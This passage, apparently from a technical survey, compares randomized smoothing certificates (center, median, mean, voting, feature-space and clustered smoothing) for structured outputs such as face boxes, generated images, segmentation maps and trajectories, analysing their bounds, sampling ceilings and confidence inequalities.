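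Kumar and Goldstein's proof covers one attacked input at a time, although they state the guarantee as if it held for all attacked inputs at once. Each query gets new noise, so each answer has its own chance, up to 0.5%, of being based on a bad center. An attacker who submits 1,000 altered inputs might get a few answers outside the bound. A user who expects many attacks should choose a smaller failure probability. This widens the margin only slightly, because the margin grows with the square root of a logarithm.

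### Perceptual distance and the factor of 10

Some useful distances do not obey the triangle inequality. LPIPS, which measures how different two images look to people, passes both images through a neural network and adds up the weighted squared differences between the network's activations. It can violate the inequality because of the squaring. For the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2.

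Squared distances still obey a weaker rule,

d(a, c) ≤ γ(d(a, b) + d(b, c)),

with γ = 2. This follows because (u + v)² is never more than 2u² + 2v². The same rule covers cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. For lists scaled to length one, it equals half the squared Euclidean distance.

The proof uses the triangle inequality twice, so the factor γ enters twice. Any two outputs in the best ball are now up to 2γr apart, which means that the sampled center may need a ball of radius 2γR at the attacked input. The route through the overlap then gives

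γ(R̂ + 2γR̂) = γ(1 + 2γ)R̂,

which is 10R̂ for γ = 2. With the exact ball, it would be 2γR, or 4R.

The square root of a weighted sum of squares is a Euclidean distance, so it obeys the triangle inequality. The defender could certify the root with the factor 3 and then square the result, which gives a slightly better bound of 9R̂. Taking roots doesn't change which distances are larger, so the center and the percentile stay the same and the improvement needs no extra computation.

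### Face boxes, generated images and reconstructions

Kumar and Goldstein tested the method on several tasks. They fixed the ratio ε/σ for each curve, so the noise grew in proportion to the perturbation size, and reported medians over fifty random test examples. They also measured the smoothing error, the distance between the smoothed answer and the base model's answer on the clean input.

The clearest result is for face detection. The base model was MTCNN, a pretrained detector, tested on celebrity photographs from CelebA. The distance between two boxes was one minus their overlap, the same ratio of shared to total area that Chiang and colleagues used. A missing box counted as no overlap. The test used 5,000 noisy copies for the center and 10,000 for the certificate, with ε from 0.1 to 0.5. At ε/σ = 2, the certified distance stayed below 0.2 for every ε tested, so the box after any allowed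 attack must overlap the clean one by at least 80%.

This is a strong result, since 3R̂ < 0.2 means that R̂ is below 0.067. For a typical photograph, all but four of the 10,000 noisy boxes must have overlapped the smoothed box by more than 93%. But the result is a median, so up to half of the fifty photographs could have weaker guarantees. If the detector had missed the face in just five of a photograph's 10,000 noisy copies, the bound for that photograph would have been 3, which is useless because the distance never exceeds 1. CelebA is also an easy test, because most of its photographs show one prominent face.

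Setting ε/σ to 2 gave tighter bounds than setting it to 1. For a fixed perturbation size, a higher ratio means less noise, so the outputs scatter less, but the ball must hold more of them. In the cup example with exact probabilities, if halving the noise also halves the scatter, R drops from 1.92 cm to 1.38 cm. With 10,000 copies, the ratio cannot go much higher because the procedure fails just above 2.

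Kumar and Goldstein also smoothed BigGAN, a model that generates 128-by-128-pixel pictures from a list of 128 numbers. The attacker changes the list slightly to produce a different-looking picture, and LPIPS measures the difference. Comparing thousands of pictures with one another takes a lot of memory and time, so this test used a variant called Smooth-HD. It draws about 30 candidate centers and compares each with a separate sample of n outputs, which it processes in batches. The candidate with the smallest median distance becomes the center. The smallest suitable ball contains more than half of the probability, so the chance that all 30 candidates fall outside it is less than one in a billion. With the 2,000 copies in this test, Smooth-HD computes about 60,000 distances instead of roughly two million, and the factor of 10 stays the same.

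The perturbations ranged from 0.01 to 0.05, far smaller than in the other tests. Kumar and Goldstein attribute this to the short input. The certified distance grew faster with ε than elsewhere because of the larger factor. The smoothing error stayed low, and the smoothed pictures looked much like the originals. Δ cannot exceed 0.5, so the paper's value of 0.8 for this test must be a misprint, and 0.08 would fit.

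The remaining tests used small pictures from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from CIFAR-10. One model compressed each picture to 256 numbers and restored it. Another rebuilt the picture from 256 measurements, which the attacker could alter. The distance between two pictures was total variation distance, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels after one picture is subtracted from the other. This distance is unaffected when a picture becomes uniformly brighter or darker, so the certificate does not limit such changes.

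As ε rose from 0.2 to 1.0, the certified distance and the smoothing error both increased, and the error stayed well below the certified distance. Kumar and Goldstein saw the same pattern when they measured distance as the angle between pictures. With Euclidean distance, their bounds were smaller than a general bound for the average output.

These small models were trained on images with the same level of noise as in smoothing. Without that training, both the certified distance and the smoothing error got worse, though the certificates remained non-trivial. The face detector and BigGAN had no such training. Most examples took one to three minutes to certify on a single 2018-era graphics card.

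### When the constants swamp the certificate

The factors of 3 and 10 matter most when the base model is less steady than the face detector. In *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, Wang and Kong (2024) applied center smoothing to attribution maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's decision. They used MNIST, cosine distance and ε = σ. A cosine distance of 0 means two maps point in the same direction, 1 means they are unrelated and 2 means they are opposites.

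| Perturbation size | Certified cosine distance |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.207 |
| 0.2 | 1.729 |
| 0.3 | 1.843 |
| 0.4 | 1.907 |
| 0.5 | 1.998 |

The certificate doesn't rule out that even the smallest attack could replace the map with an unrelated one. Wang and Kong were promoting a rival method, but the result is plausible. With a factor of 10, a bound below 1 requires R̂ below 0.1, so nearly all the noisy maps would need a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the center. The bound also doesn't shrink to zero as the perturbation does, because the ball must always hold at least half of the outputs.

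Researchers have continued to use center smoothing for outputs that are naturally compared by distance. Schuchardt and colleagues applied it to predicted forces on atoms, and *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) used it as a baseline for models that make many predictions at once.

As with labels, the certificate does not show that the answer is correct. If the clean box misses the face, the attacked box will miss it in nearly the same way. The triangle inequality also limits how far the attacked answer can be from the truth, but this limit can be computed only on test sets, where the true answer is known. If the clean box is 0.1 from the true box and the certified distance is 0.2, the attacked box is at most 0.3 from the true box, so the two overlap by at least 70%.

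### Averaging features instead

*Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to one kind of structured output, the features produced by image encoders such as CLIP. A feature is a list of numbers that represents a picture, and other models use it to match captions or answer questions. Features have a meaningful average, so the method scales each one to length one and averages them over the noise.

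Let S be the average of (1 + cosine)/2, where the cosine compares the feature of each noisy copy with the feature of the clean image. This quantity lies between 0 and 1, so the certificate for average scores applies to it. After a change of size ε, the cosine between the averaged feature and the clean feature is at least

2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1,

provided that this is positive. If the noisy features have an average cosine of 0.9 with the clean one, S is 0.95, and at ε/σ = 0.5 the cosine stays above about 0.75. The method has no factor of 3 or 10 and needs no distances between pairs of samples. However, the guarantee is relative to the base model's feature for the clean image, whereas center smoothing compares two smoothed answers.

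To help the encoder cope with noise, Xia and colleagues added a denoiser before it and a small correction module after it, leaving the encoder unchanged. They tested 2,500 ImageNet pictures with 10,000 noisy copies each. The table gives the percentage of pictures with a certified cosine above 0.5, at σ = 0.5.

| Encoder | Encoder alone, ε = 0.25 | With added modules, ε = 0.25 | With added modules, ε = 0.5 | With added modules, ε = 0.75 |
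|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2.6 | 94.3 | 37.2 | 0.8 |
| SigLIP 2 | 5.6 | 98.1 | 56.4 | 2.3 |
| EVA-CLIP | 0.1 | 74.0 | 22.0 | 0.0 |

In a direct attack of size 2, CLIP with the added modules kept a cosine similarity above 0.5 on 98% of the pictures, compared with 30% for EVA-CLIP. The certificates, however, did not extend beyond attacks of size 0.75.

However, a certified cosine of 0.5 does not by itself guarantee that a picture's best-matching caption will stay the same. Xia and colleagues derive the cosine needed for that. If a picture scores 0.30 with one caption and 0.25 with another, and the captions have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, the picture's feature must keep a cosine of about 0.999 with its original value.

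For generated text, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) turns the problem into classification instead of using a distance. A separate model or rule, called an oracle, assigns each response to a class, such as a robot command, "harmful" or "harmless", or groups answers that mean the same thing. This suits language better than a simple edit distance, because inserting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of an instruction. But the certificate depends on the oracle's sorting, and it does not limit how much a response can change within its class.

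## What each scheme certifies for the same outputs

The papers that introduced the four schemes used different models, noise levels, sample sizes and failure probabilities, so their published results don't show which scheme has the tightest certificate. Applying all four to the same noisy outputs removes those differences. The comparison first uses exact probabilities, then adds sampling error.

### Outputs on which the schemes agree

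Expected-value smoothing reproduces majority voting when the model scores its top label 1 and every other label 0 on each noisy copy, because the average scores are then the vote shares. The bounded-mean certificate applies the shift bound to those shares, and comparing the top two shares gives the two-class radius.

The median agrees with the vote when there are only two outcomes. If each noisy copy scores 1 when its label is A and 0 otherwise, the median score is 1 when A has more than half the votes. The median is guaranteed to stay 1 as long as the certificate's lower percentile, Φ(−ε/σ), is above the share of zeros, 1 − pA. This holds for ε below σΦ⁻¹(pA), which is the one-class radius.

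Chiang and colleagues number the labels and take the median of the numbers, so with three or more labels the result can depend on how they are ordered. If 40% of the copies return label 1, 20% return label 2 and 40% return label 3, the median is label 2, the least common of the three. A label with more than half the votes is always the median, whatever its number.

Center smoothing also gives the one-class radius if the distance between two labels is 0 when they match and 1 when they differ. When label A has at least half the votes, the smallest ball that qualifies is the ball of radius 0 around A. It keeps more than half the votes for any input perturbation smaller than σΦ⁻¹(pA), so within that range R is 0 and the label cannot change. The factor of 3 in Kumar and Goldstein's practical certificate has no effect here, since 3 × 0 is 0. Their allowance for sampling error, Δ = 0.05, requires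 the ball to keep 55% of the votes instead of 50%, which reduces the certified radius from 1.28σ to 1.16σ for pA = 0.9.

If no label has half the votes, center smoothing's smallest ball has radius 1 and can be centered on any label, so the choice of label is arbitrary. Center smoothing therefore has no counterpart to the two-class radius, which can certify a label with 45% of the votes.

The schemes agree in these cases because every certificate applies the shift bound to yes/no events, as Schuchardt and colleagues describe. A yes/no output has only one such event, so every scheme applies the bound to the same event.

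For numerical outputs, even the answers can differ between schemes. If the outputs follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, which has many small values and a long tail of large ones, expected-value smoothing returns 1 and median smoothing returns 0.69. Center smoothing returns 0.35, the midpoint of the shortest interval that holds half the outputs, which runs from 0 to 0.69. The user has to decide which of these three summaries is the right answer before comparing their stability.

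### Normally distributed outputs

Chiang and colleagues illustrate the median's advantage with outputs that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The mean, median and center are then all 0, so only the certificates differ.

One base model with this output distribution is a linear model whose output rises by 1 when the input moves a distance σ in a particular direction. An attack of size ε in that direction moves every output by ε/σ, so the mean, median and center also move by ε/σ. So no certificate that uses only the output distribution can give a bound below ε/σ. The table shows how close each scheme's bound comes to ε/σ.

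| Scheme and information used | ε/σ = 0.5 | ε/σ = 1 | ε/σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Mean, whole distribution | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Mean, variance only | 0.53 | 1.31 | 7.32 |
| Mean, variance and a gradient of zero | 0.18 | 0.85 | 7.04 |
| Center, exact smallest ball (2R) | 2.04 | 2.82 | 4.56 |
| Center, chosen from the sampled outputs (3R) | 3.05 | 4.23 | 6.83 |

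The median reaches the lowest possible value because its certificate uses the percentiles Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ), which lie at −ε/σ and ε/σ for a standard normal distribution.

The certificate of Kumar and colleagues, which applies the shift bound at many thresholds, gives an equally good bound for the mean. The share of outputs above a threshold t is Φ(−t), and an attack can raise it to at most Φ(ε/σ − t). This upper bound is the share above t for a normal distribution centered on ε/σ, so the average cannot exceed ε/σ. Kumar and colleagues state their theorem for outputs with known limits, but the limits can be arbitrarily wide when the probabilities are exact, because the tails of a normal distribution contribute almost nothing.

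Chiang and colleagues point out that the bounded-mean certificate gives no guarantee for these outputs. This is a limitation of the certificate, since the mean of normally distributed outputs is as stable as their median.

The variance-only bound of Zhang and Frank stays close to ε/σ for small perturbations and then grows very fast, because it has to hold for every base model whose outputs have a variance of 1. That includes a model that returns rare, enormous values on the very inputs the attack will make common. Knowing that the outputs are normally distributed would rule out such a model, but the bound uses only their variance.

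Adding the gradient can lower the bound below ε/σ. This is consistent with the linear example, because a gradient of zero rules out the linear model. A base model whose output depends only on how far the input has moved along a line, not on which way, can have normally distributed outputs and a smoothed gradient of zero. The percentile certificate still returns ε/σ for such a model, since it cannot use the gradient. At ε = 2σ the gradient no longer helps much, but the defender can use the smaller of the two valid bounds, which is the 2.00 from the whole distribution.

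Center smoothing has the loosest bound for small perturbations, but it becomes tighter than the variance-only bound on the mean at about 1.7σ, or 1.96σ with the factor of 3. This happens because its ball excludes the extreme outputs that make the variance bound grow fast.

Solving the bounds for the radius gives the certified radius for an allowed change t in the answer. The radius is σt for the median, σ√(log(1 + t²)) for the mean with the variance bound, and σΦ⁻¹(2Φ(t/2) − 1) for the exact center. If the center's bound has the factor of 3, t/3 replaces t/2.

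| Allowed change | Median, or mean from whole distribution | Mean, variance only | Center, 2R | Center, 3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ | 0.83σ | none | none |
| 2 | 2.00σ | 1.27σ | 0.48σ | none |
| 3 | 3.00σ | 1.52σ | 1.11σ | 0.48σ |
| 5 | 5.00σ | 1.81σ | 2.24σ | 1.31σ |

Majority voting can't handle these outputs directly, because no two of them match. If the defender sorts them into bins of width 2, the bin from −1 to 1 holds 68.3% of the votes and keeps its majority up to a radius of 0.48σ. The exact center has the same radius for an allowed change of 2, because both certificates require more than half of the outputs to stay between −1 and 1. But if the bin edges fall at −2, 0 and 2, the two middle bins tie at 47.7% each, so voting certifies nothing. Center smoothing avoids this problem by placing its interval where the outputs are.

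### As the perturbation shrinks to zero

Without an attack, the answer doesn't change, so a perfect output bound would fall to zero as ε does. For normally distributed outputs, the median's bound and every bound for the mean do this. The center's bound falls only to 1.35, because the ball must contain half of the outputs even when ε is zero. With the factor of 3, the limit is 2.02. Including Δ = 0.05 and the margin for 10,000 copies raises that limit to about 2.35.

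A certificate that uses only the radius of the ball cannot avoid this floor, because the center can jump for some output distributions. If the outputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, every interval of length 0.5 in that range holds exactly half of them, and the center can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. An arbitrarily small perturbation that makes high outputs slightly more common can move it from 0.25 to 0.75. R is then just above 0.25, so the bound of 2R is just above 0.5, the distance the center moved.

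Normal outputs have a single shortest interval, so their center cannot jump in this way. A certificate that used the shape of the distribution could probably give a much smaller bound for them, but Kumar and Goldstein's certificate uses only distances from the center.

The user can still get a small bound for a small perturbation by reducing the noise as well. If the base model is roughly linear near the input, the spread of its outputs is proportional to σ, so halving both ε and σ halves the center's bound. Schuchardt and colleagues suggest this may explain why the certified output distance in their results on molecular forces grew roughly in proportion to the noise. The ball's radius, R̂, always lies between the median and the largest sampled distance from the smoothed answer. They say the same of the certified output distance, but that bound is three times R̂.

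### Rare outliers and separate clusters

Normally distributed outputs are an easy case for the mean because extreme values are rare. We then replace 0.1% of the outputs with the value 100 and leave the rest unchanged.

| Scheme and information used | ε/σ = 0.5 | ε/σ = 1 | ε/σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.02 |
| Center, 2R | 2.04 | 2.82 | 4.59 |
| Mean, whole distribution | 0.87 | 2.68 | 15.2 |
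| Mean, variance only | 1.77 | 4.35 | 24.3 |

The median and center bounds hardly change. Both bounds for the mean increase, and this time a better certificate would not help, because an attack at ε = 2σ can raise the share of outliers from 0.1% to 13.8% and move the mean itself by about 15. The median's bound also jumps, but not until ε = 3.09σ.

Clustered outputs favour the mean in one respect. The next table covers a base model that returns only −5 or 5. The mean bounds use the whole output distribution, but for two-valued outputs, using the output limits gives the same result.

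| Share of outputs at each value | Scheme | ε/σ = 0.5 | ε/σ = 1 | ε/σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | Mean | 1.91 | 3.41 | 4.77 |
| | Median | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| | Center, 2R | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 90% and 10% | Mean | 1.17 | 2.89 | 6.64 |
| | Median | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| | Center, 2R | 0 | 0 | 20 |

When the outputs are evenly split, the smallest attack can switch the median from one value to the other. The center can switch too, and its bound of 20 is twice the largest possible change. The mean moves gradually, but it starts at 0, which the base model never returns.

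An even split also makes the median and center unreliable without an attack. The sample median falls on whichever value is more common among the sampled outputs, so the same input can get −5 on one query and 5 on the next. Majority voting would nearly always abstain, but center smoothing's abstention test doesn't detect the even split, because each value makes up about half of the outputs.

With a 90–10 split, the median and center, like a vote, don't move until ε reaches 1.28σ, the one-class radius for pA = 0.9. Beyond that they can jump the full distance. The mean may already have moved by 4 at that point. The median is therefore better for a user who can tolerate no change, but the mean gives a larger radius if a change of 7 is tolerable and a change of 10 is not.

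### Box coordinates with known limits

The sides of a box in a photograph have natural limits, so the bounded-mean certificate applies. Consider a vertical side halfway across an image 416 pixels wide, with ε/σ = 1.44, the ratio that Chiang and colleagues used for object detection. The average is at the midpoint, so p = 0.5, and the largest possible change is

416 × (Φ(1.44) − 0.5) ≈ 177 pixels.

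The certificate allows the side to be anywhere from pixel 31 to pixel 385. If the noisy positions are normal with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, the other certificates are far tighter:

| Scheme and information used | Largest change (pixels) |
|---|---|
| Median, or mean from whole distribution | 7.2 |
| Mean, variance only | 13.2 |
| Center, 2R | 17.8 |
| Center, 3R | 26.7 |
| Mean, limits only | 177 |

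The bounded-mean certificate would match the median's only if the defender knew in advance that the side lay within a range of 17 pixels. The median's bound would be as bad as 177 pixels only if the noisy positions had a standard deviation of 123 pixels, enough to scatter them over the whole image.

### The largest perturbation a sample can certify

A finite sample adds a ceiling on the perturbation size. For majority voting, the best possible result is that all n noisy copies return the same label. Even then, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit on its share is F^(1/n), where F is the failure probability. Cohen and colleagues conclude that no radius can exceed

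σΦ⁻¹(F^(1/n)).

With 100,000 copies and F = 0.001, the limit on the share is 0.99993 and the ceiling on the radius is 3.81σ. Their certified accuracy is therefore zero above a radius of 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and above 1.91 at σ = 0.5. Their summary table mistakenly gives σ = 0.5 for the 19% certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0, which only the model with σ = 1.0 could have reached.

For the median, the chance that even the largest output falls below the true percentile is at most Φ(ε/σ)ⁿ. Setting this equal to F gives the same formula as for voting. That formula gives the limit of 2.53σ in the object-detection experiments.

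Center smoothing cannot certify against a perturbation so large that the share of outputs the ball must hold, plus the sampling margin, exceeds 100%. With F = 0.005 and Δ = 0.05, this limits the perturbation to 2.01σ for the 10,000 copies that Kumar and Goldstein used in two experiments and to 2.82σ for their usual million.

The certified radius also has a ceiling when the certificate uses average scores. *MACER* (2020), which trains classifiers to have large certified radii, includes a procedure that certifies the average score with Hoeffding's inequality. If every score is 1, the lower limit on the average is 1 − √(ln(1/F)/(2n)), where n is the sample size and F is the failure probability. With the values Cohen and colleagues used for voting, the largest radius this procedure can certify is 2.52σ.

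| Scheme | Copies | Failure probability | Inequality | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 100,000 | 0.001 | Clopper–Pearson | 3.81σ |
| Mean of scores | 100,000 | 0.001 | Hoeffding | 2.52σ |
| Median | 2,000 | 0.00001 | Binomial | 2.53σ |
| Center | 10,000 | 0.005 | Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz | 2.01σ |
| Center | 1,000,000 | 0.005 | Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz | 2.82σ |

The order of the schemes comes almost entirely from the last two choices in each row and the number of copies, so it is not a ranking of the schemes themselves. With 10,000 copies and F = 0.001, the ceiling for both voting and the median is 3.20σ. Center smoothing would have the same ceiling if it used a binomial limit and Δ were zero, and Δ = 0.05 lowers it by only 0.13σ. A sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any scores between 0 and 1, gives a lower limit of F^(1/n) when every score is 1, so the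 mean of scores can also reach 3.20σ.

The schemes share a ceiling because n identical outputs cannot rule out a different output on a small share of the noise. If that share were about 6.9/n, all n outputs would still be identical with probability one in a thousand. A large enough attack can raise the share to one half.

Zhang and Frank's variance certificate uses approximate confidence intervals, which can miss a rare, very large output. This is the only reason its radius appears to exceed the ceiling when all outputs are identical, which would make the estimated variance zero and the radius infinite.

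The random draw that Voráček adds to the Clopper–Pearson interval raises the voting ceiling slightly. With 100,000 unanimous votes, half of the draws give a radius of at least 3.84σ instead of 3.81σ. The radius no longer has a hard maximum, but only because one draw in a thousand makes it infinite, which uses up the entire failure probability. The gain is larger with 100 unanimous votes, where half of the draws give at least 1.55σ instead of 1.50σ.

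### How much the confidence inequality costs

When the outputs are nearly unanimous, the choice of inequality matters far more than the choice of scheme. Voráček notes that the width of a binomial confidence interval shrinks as 1/√n in the middle of the range but as 1/n near the ends. The basic Hoeffding margin shrinks as 1/√n everywhere, and the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz margin in center smoothing has the same formula. The table gives the number of unanimous copies needed to certify a given radius with each type of limit at F = 0.001.

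| Radius | Binomial limit | Hoeffding margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 40 | 138 |
| 2σ | 301 | about 6,700 |
| 3σ | 5,114 | 1.9 million |
| 4σ | 218,000 | 3.4 billion |

Cohen and colleagues say 4σ requires about 100,000 copies. This is the right order of magnitude, but their formula gives about twice that number.

When the scores barely vary, empirical Bernstein limits recover most of the certified radius lost with Hoeffding's limits. Delattre and colleagues list both for continuous scores. With 100,000 scores of exactly 1, the largest radius that can be certified is 3.57σ with empirical Bernstein and 2.52σ with basic Hoeffding.

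For center smoothing, we can separate how much each step loosens the bound. The next table uses normal outputs again and gives typical bounds, with 10,000 copies and F = 0.005 in the last two rows.

| Version of the center certificate | ε/σ = 1 | ε/σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact smallest ball, exact probabilities | 2.82 | 4.56 |
| Center chosen from the sampled outputs | 4.23 | 6.83 |
| Allowance of Δ = 0.05 added | 4.54 | 7.18 |
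| Binomial sampling limit added | 4.65 | 7.41 |
| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz margin instead | 4.74 | 10.5 |

At ε = σ, most of the increase comes from restricting the center to sampled outputs, and replacing the inequality would save only 2%. At 2σ, which is close to the ceiling, the inequality adds about 3 to the bound, more than the restriction does. The same number of copies and failure probability would raise the median's bound from 1.00 to 1.04 at ε = σ and from 2.00 to 2.07 at 2σ. So a better inequality would tighten center smoothing's bound for large perturbations, but that bound would still be several times the median's.

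Tighter confidence limits would help the mean more. In the 416-pixel example, the certificate that uses the whole distribution gives 7.2 pixels with exact probabilities. With 100,000 copies and F = 0.001, Kumar and colleagues' margin is 0.6%, so the defender must assume that 0.6% of the noisy positions lie at the edge of the image. An attack could raise that share to 14.4%, which increases the bound to about 35 pixels. Roughly 30 of those pixels come from outputs that never appeared in the sample. Binomial limits at 100 thresholds, each with a failure probability of 0.00001, would reduce those 30 pixels to under 3 without any more runs of the base model.

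The sample size matters much less for inputs well below the ceiling. Cutting the sample from 100,000 to 1,000 reduces the voting radius from 3.81σ to 2.46σ when all the copies agree, but by only about 0.15σ when 90% agree. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) analyses how reducing the sample affects the certified radius, and compares the Clopper–Pearson limit, which has no closed formula, with a simpler expression.

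## Outputs with many parts, several modes or symmetries

A segmentation model gives every pixel a label, such as "road" or "sky", and a trajectory model predicts a car's position at many future moments. The defender can certify each part of such an output separately or the whole output at once. Voting, averaging and taking medians work part by part, so their certificates give a list of stable labels or a range for each number. Center smoothing gives one distance for the whole output.

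### Voting on every pixel

*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) describes two direct ways to apply majority voting to segmentation. One treats each complete label map as a single label and votes on maps. This is mathematically sound, but noisy copies of an image hardly ever produce identical maps. If each pixel in a 500 by 375 image independently kept its usual label on 99.99% of the copies, every pixel would have its usual label on only about one copy in 140 million.

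The other way holds a separate vote for each pixel, using the same noisy copies for all of them. SegCertify, an algorithm by Fischer and colleagues, does this and adds a threshold τ above one half. A pixel gets a label only if that label's share of the votes is provably above τ, and otherwise the model abstains. Every labelled pixel then has a certified radius of at least σΦ⁻¹(τ), which is 0.67σ for τ = 0.75. Without abstention, the whole map would be stable only up to the radius of its least stable pixel, which is often on the edge of an object. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) extends SegCertify by giving unstable pixels a coarser label, such as "vehicle" instead of "car", so the model abstains less.

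When each part has its own vote, a joint guarantee requires a smaller failure probability for each vote. If each of the 187,500 pixels in the example had a failure probability of 0.001, up to 187 of them could have a false certificate on average. For a joint failure probability of 0.001, the Bonferroni correction gives each pixel a failure probability of about five in a billion. With 1,000 noisy copies and τ = 0.75, a label then needs about 83% of the votes instead of 79%.

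SegCertify recovers some of this with the Holm correction, which ranks the pixels by the strength of their evidence and tests them in that order. The first pixel must meet the full Bonferroni standard, the second a standard calculated for one fewer pixel, and so on until a pixel fails. If 180,000 pixels have passed, the failure probability is divided among only 7,500 pixels for the next test, and the next pixel needs about 82% of the votes. The correction requires no extra copies, but it helps only a little because the required share of votes depends weakly on the failure probability.

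### One attack on many pixels

Certifying each pixel's prediction separately and counting those that could change also overestimates what an attacker can do, because it allows a different perturbation for every pixel. A real attacker has to choose one altered image for all of them. A collective certificate bounds how many predictions a single perturbation can change.

If every pixel's vote uses the same noise, this makes no difference. Each certificate then depends only on the length of the perturbation, so one that is long enough to defeat each of two certificates defeats both together. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* makes the certificates depend on location as well. It divides the image into cells. To label the pixels in one cell, it adds little noise there and more noise farther away, on the assumption that nearby pixels matter most. If the top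 label has a share p and coordinate i has noise level σᵢ, the label stays the same as long as

Σ (δᵢ/σᵢ)² < Φ⁻¹(p)².

Suppose the image has two halves, and each half is labelled using noise of 0.2 in that half and 1.0 in the other, with p = 0.9 throughout. A perturbation of length 0.26 can defeat the certificates in one half if it stays within that half. To defeat the certificates in both halves, the attacker must split the perturbation between them, which takes a total length of at least 0.36. At ε = 0.3, at least one half is therefore guaranteed to keep its labels, although considering each certificate separately would guarantee neither half.

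With many cells, finding the attacker's best division requires solving a mixed-integer linear program, which can take very long. The paper relaxes it to an ordinary linear program, which is much faster to solve and still gives a valid limit.

The main tests used 100 photographs from the Pascal-VOC collection and measured quality by the average overlap between predicted and true regions. With 15 cells and 10,240 noisy copies per cell, one localized model reached an overlap of 52.4% and an average certified radius of 0.25, compared with 46.3% and 0.24 for per-pixel voting at σ = 0.1. In another setting, the collective calculation raised the largest certifiable perturbation from 0.45 to 1.15.

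Most of localized smoothing's advantage disappeared when both methods used the same number of copies. Its fifteen cells need 15 times as many copies as per-pixel voting, which did better over most of the range when it also used 153,600. Localized smoothing kept its lead on Citeseer, a network of linked research papers, where the model labels each paper and the noise flips the paper's attributes. It used only five groups there, and the labels depend mostly on neighbouring papers.

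Center smoothing can also give a collective certificate, with the number of differing pixels as the distance. In a test with a segmentation model that handled each quarter of the image separately, per-pixel voting and localized smoothing both beat center smoothing. To see why, suppose there are two possible labels, and each pixel independently gets its usual one on 90% of the noisy copies. Voting returns the usual label everywhere, with a radius of 1.28σ. But two noisy maps typically differ on 18% of their pixels, so a center chosen from the sampled maps gets a bound of about 54% of the pixels, even for a tiny perturbation. The chosen map also has the unusual label on nearly 10% of its pixels.

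### From a box to a distance

For numerical outputs, separate certificates give each coordinate a lower and an upper bound. Together these form a box that contains every answer an attack can produce. A user who wants a limit on the overall distance needs a ball around the clean answer that contains the whole box. For Euclidean distance, its radius is the distance from the clean answer to the farthest corner:

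√( Σ (largest possible change in coordinate m)² ).

Schuchardt and colleagues describe this conversion but print the condition backwards, requiring the box to contain the ball when the ball should contain the box. If one coordinate can change by 1 and another by 100, the box contains a ball of radius 1, yet the answer could move by 100.

The conversion can be very loose when there are many coordinates. The table shows this for a linear model with 100 output coordinates that vary independently under noise, each with standard deviation 1. It gives the largest change an attack can cause and the limits from three certificates, assuming exact probabilities. The sampled center is the best of 10,000 outputs.

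| ε/σ | Actual largest change | Box from medians | Center, exact (2R) | Center, sampled (3R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 20 | 38 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 21 | 40 |

The box is ten times too large because it allows all 100 coordinates to reach their limits at once, just as separate pixel certificates allow the attacker to use a different image for each pixel. Center smoothing does even worse here, because no small ball contains half of the outputs when the 100 coordinates are independent. It does better when the noise moves all the coordinates together or barely changes the whole output.

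For averages, the defender can avoid the box because Zhang and Frank's variance formula applies to the average along any direction, not only along the coordinate axes. If C is the largest variance in any direction, the whole vector of averages moves by at most √(C(exp(ε²/σ²) − 1)). In the example, this bound is 0.10 at ε = 0.1σ and 1.31 at ε = σ. The formula is still sensitive to outliers.

### When the outputs form several groups

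Suppose a car at a junction is equally likely to turn left, drive straight on or turn right. After a few seconds it will be 10 metres to the left and 5 ahead, 20 metres ahead, or 10 metres to the right and 5 ahead. The average of these positions is 10 metres straight ahead, and the coordinate-wise median is 5 metres straight ahead. Neither is where the car would be in any of the three cases. The median combines the sideways position from driving straight on with the forward position from turning.

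Center smoothing returns one of the sampled positions, so its answer is always a place the car might go. But a ball that holds half of the outputs has to reach a second group, which is at least 18 metres away, so the factor of 3 makes the output bound at least 54 metres. The answer also leaves out the other two possibilities, which another driver needs to know about.

Figueiredo and colleagues keep all the groups and apply trimmed smoothing (averaging after dropping the extremes) within each one. Their method, clustered α-smoothing, is meant for base models that are themselves random and can predict different paths for the same input.

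1. Run the base model on many noisy copies and sort the outputs into clusters.
2. In each cluster, drop the highest and lowest values of every coordinate and average the rest.
3. Return one of the cluster averages at random, with a probability equal to that cluster's share of the copies.

The certificate draws a box around most of each cluster and assigns every possible output to its nearest box. It then gives a lower limit on the probability that the answer falls inside one of the boxes after an attack. For a single cluster, the calculation adds up, over every possible number s of outputs assigned to it, the product of three factors:

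- s/N, the chance of choosing this cluster, where N is the number of copies
- the probability that exactly s outputs are assigned to the cluster
- the probability that few enough of them miss the box for trimming to remove them all.

The shift bound limits the last two factors. With several clusters, computing the certificate requires searching for the worst combination of shares that add up to one.

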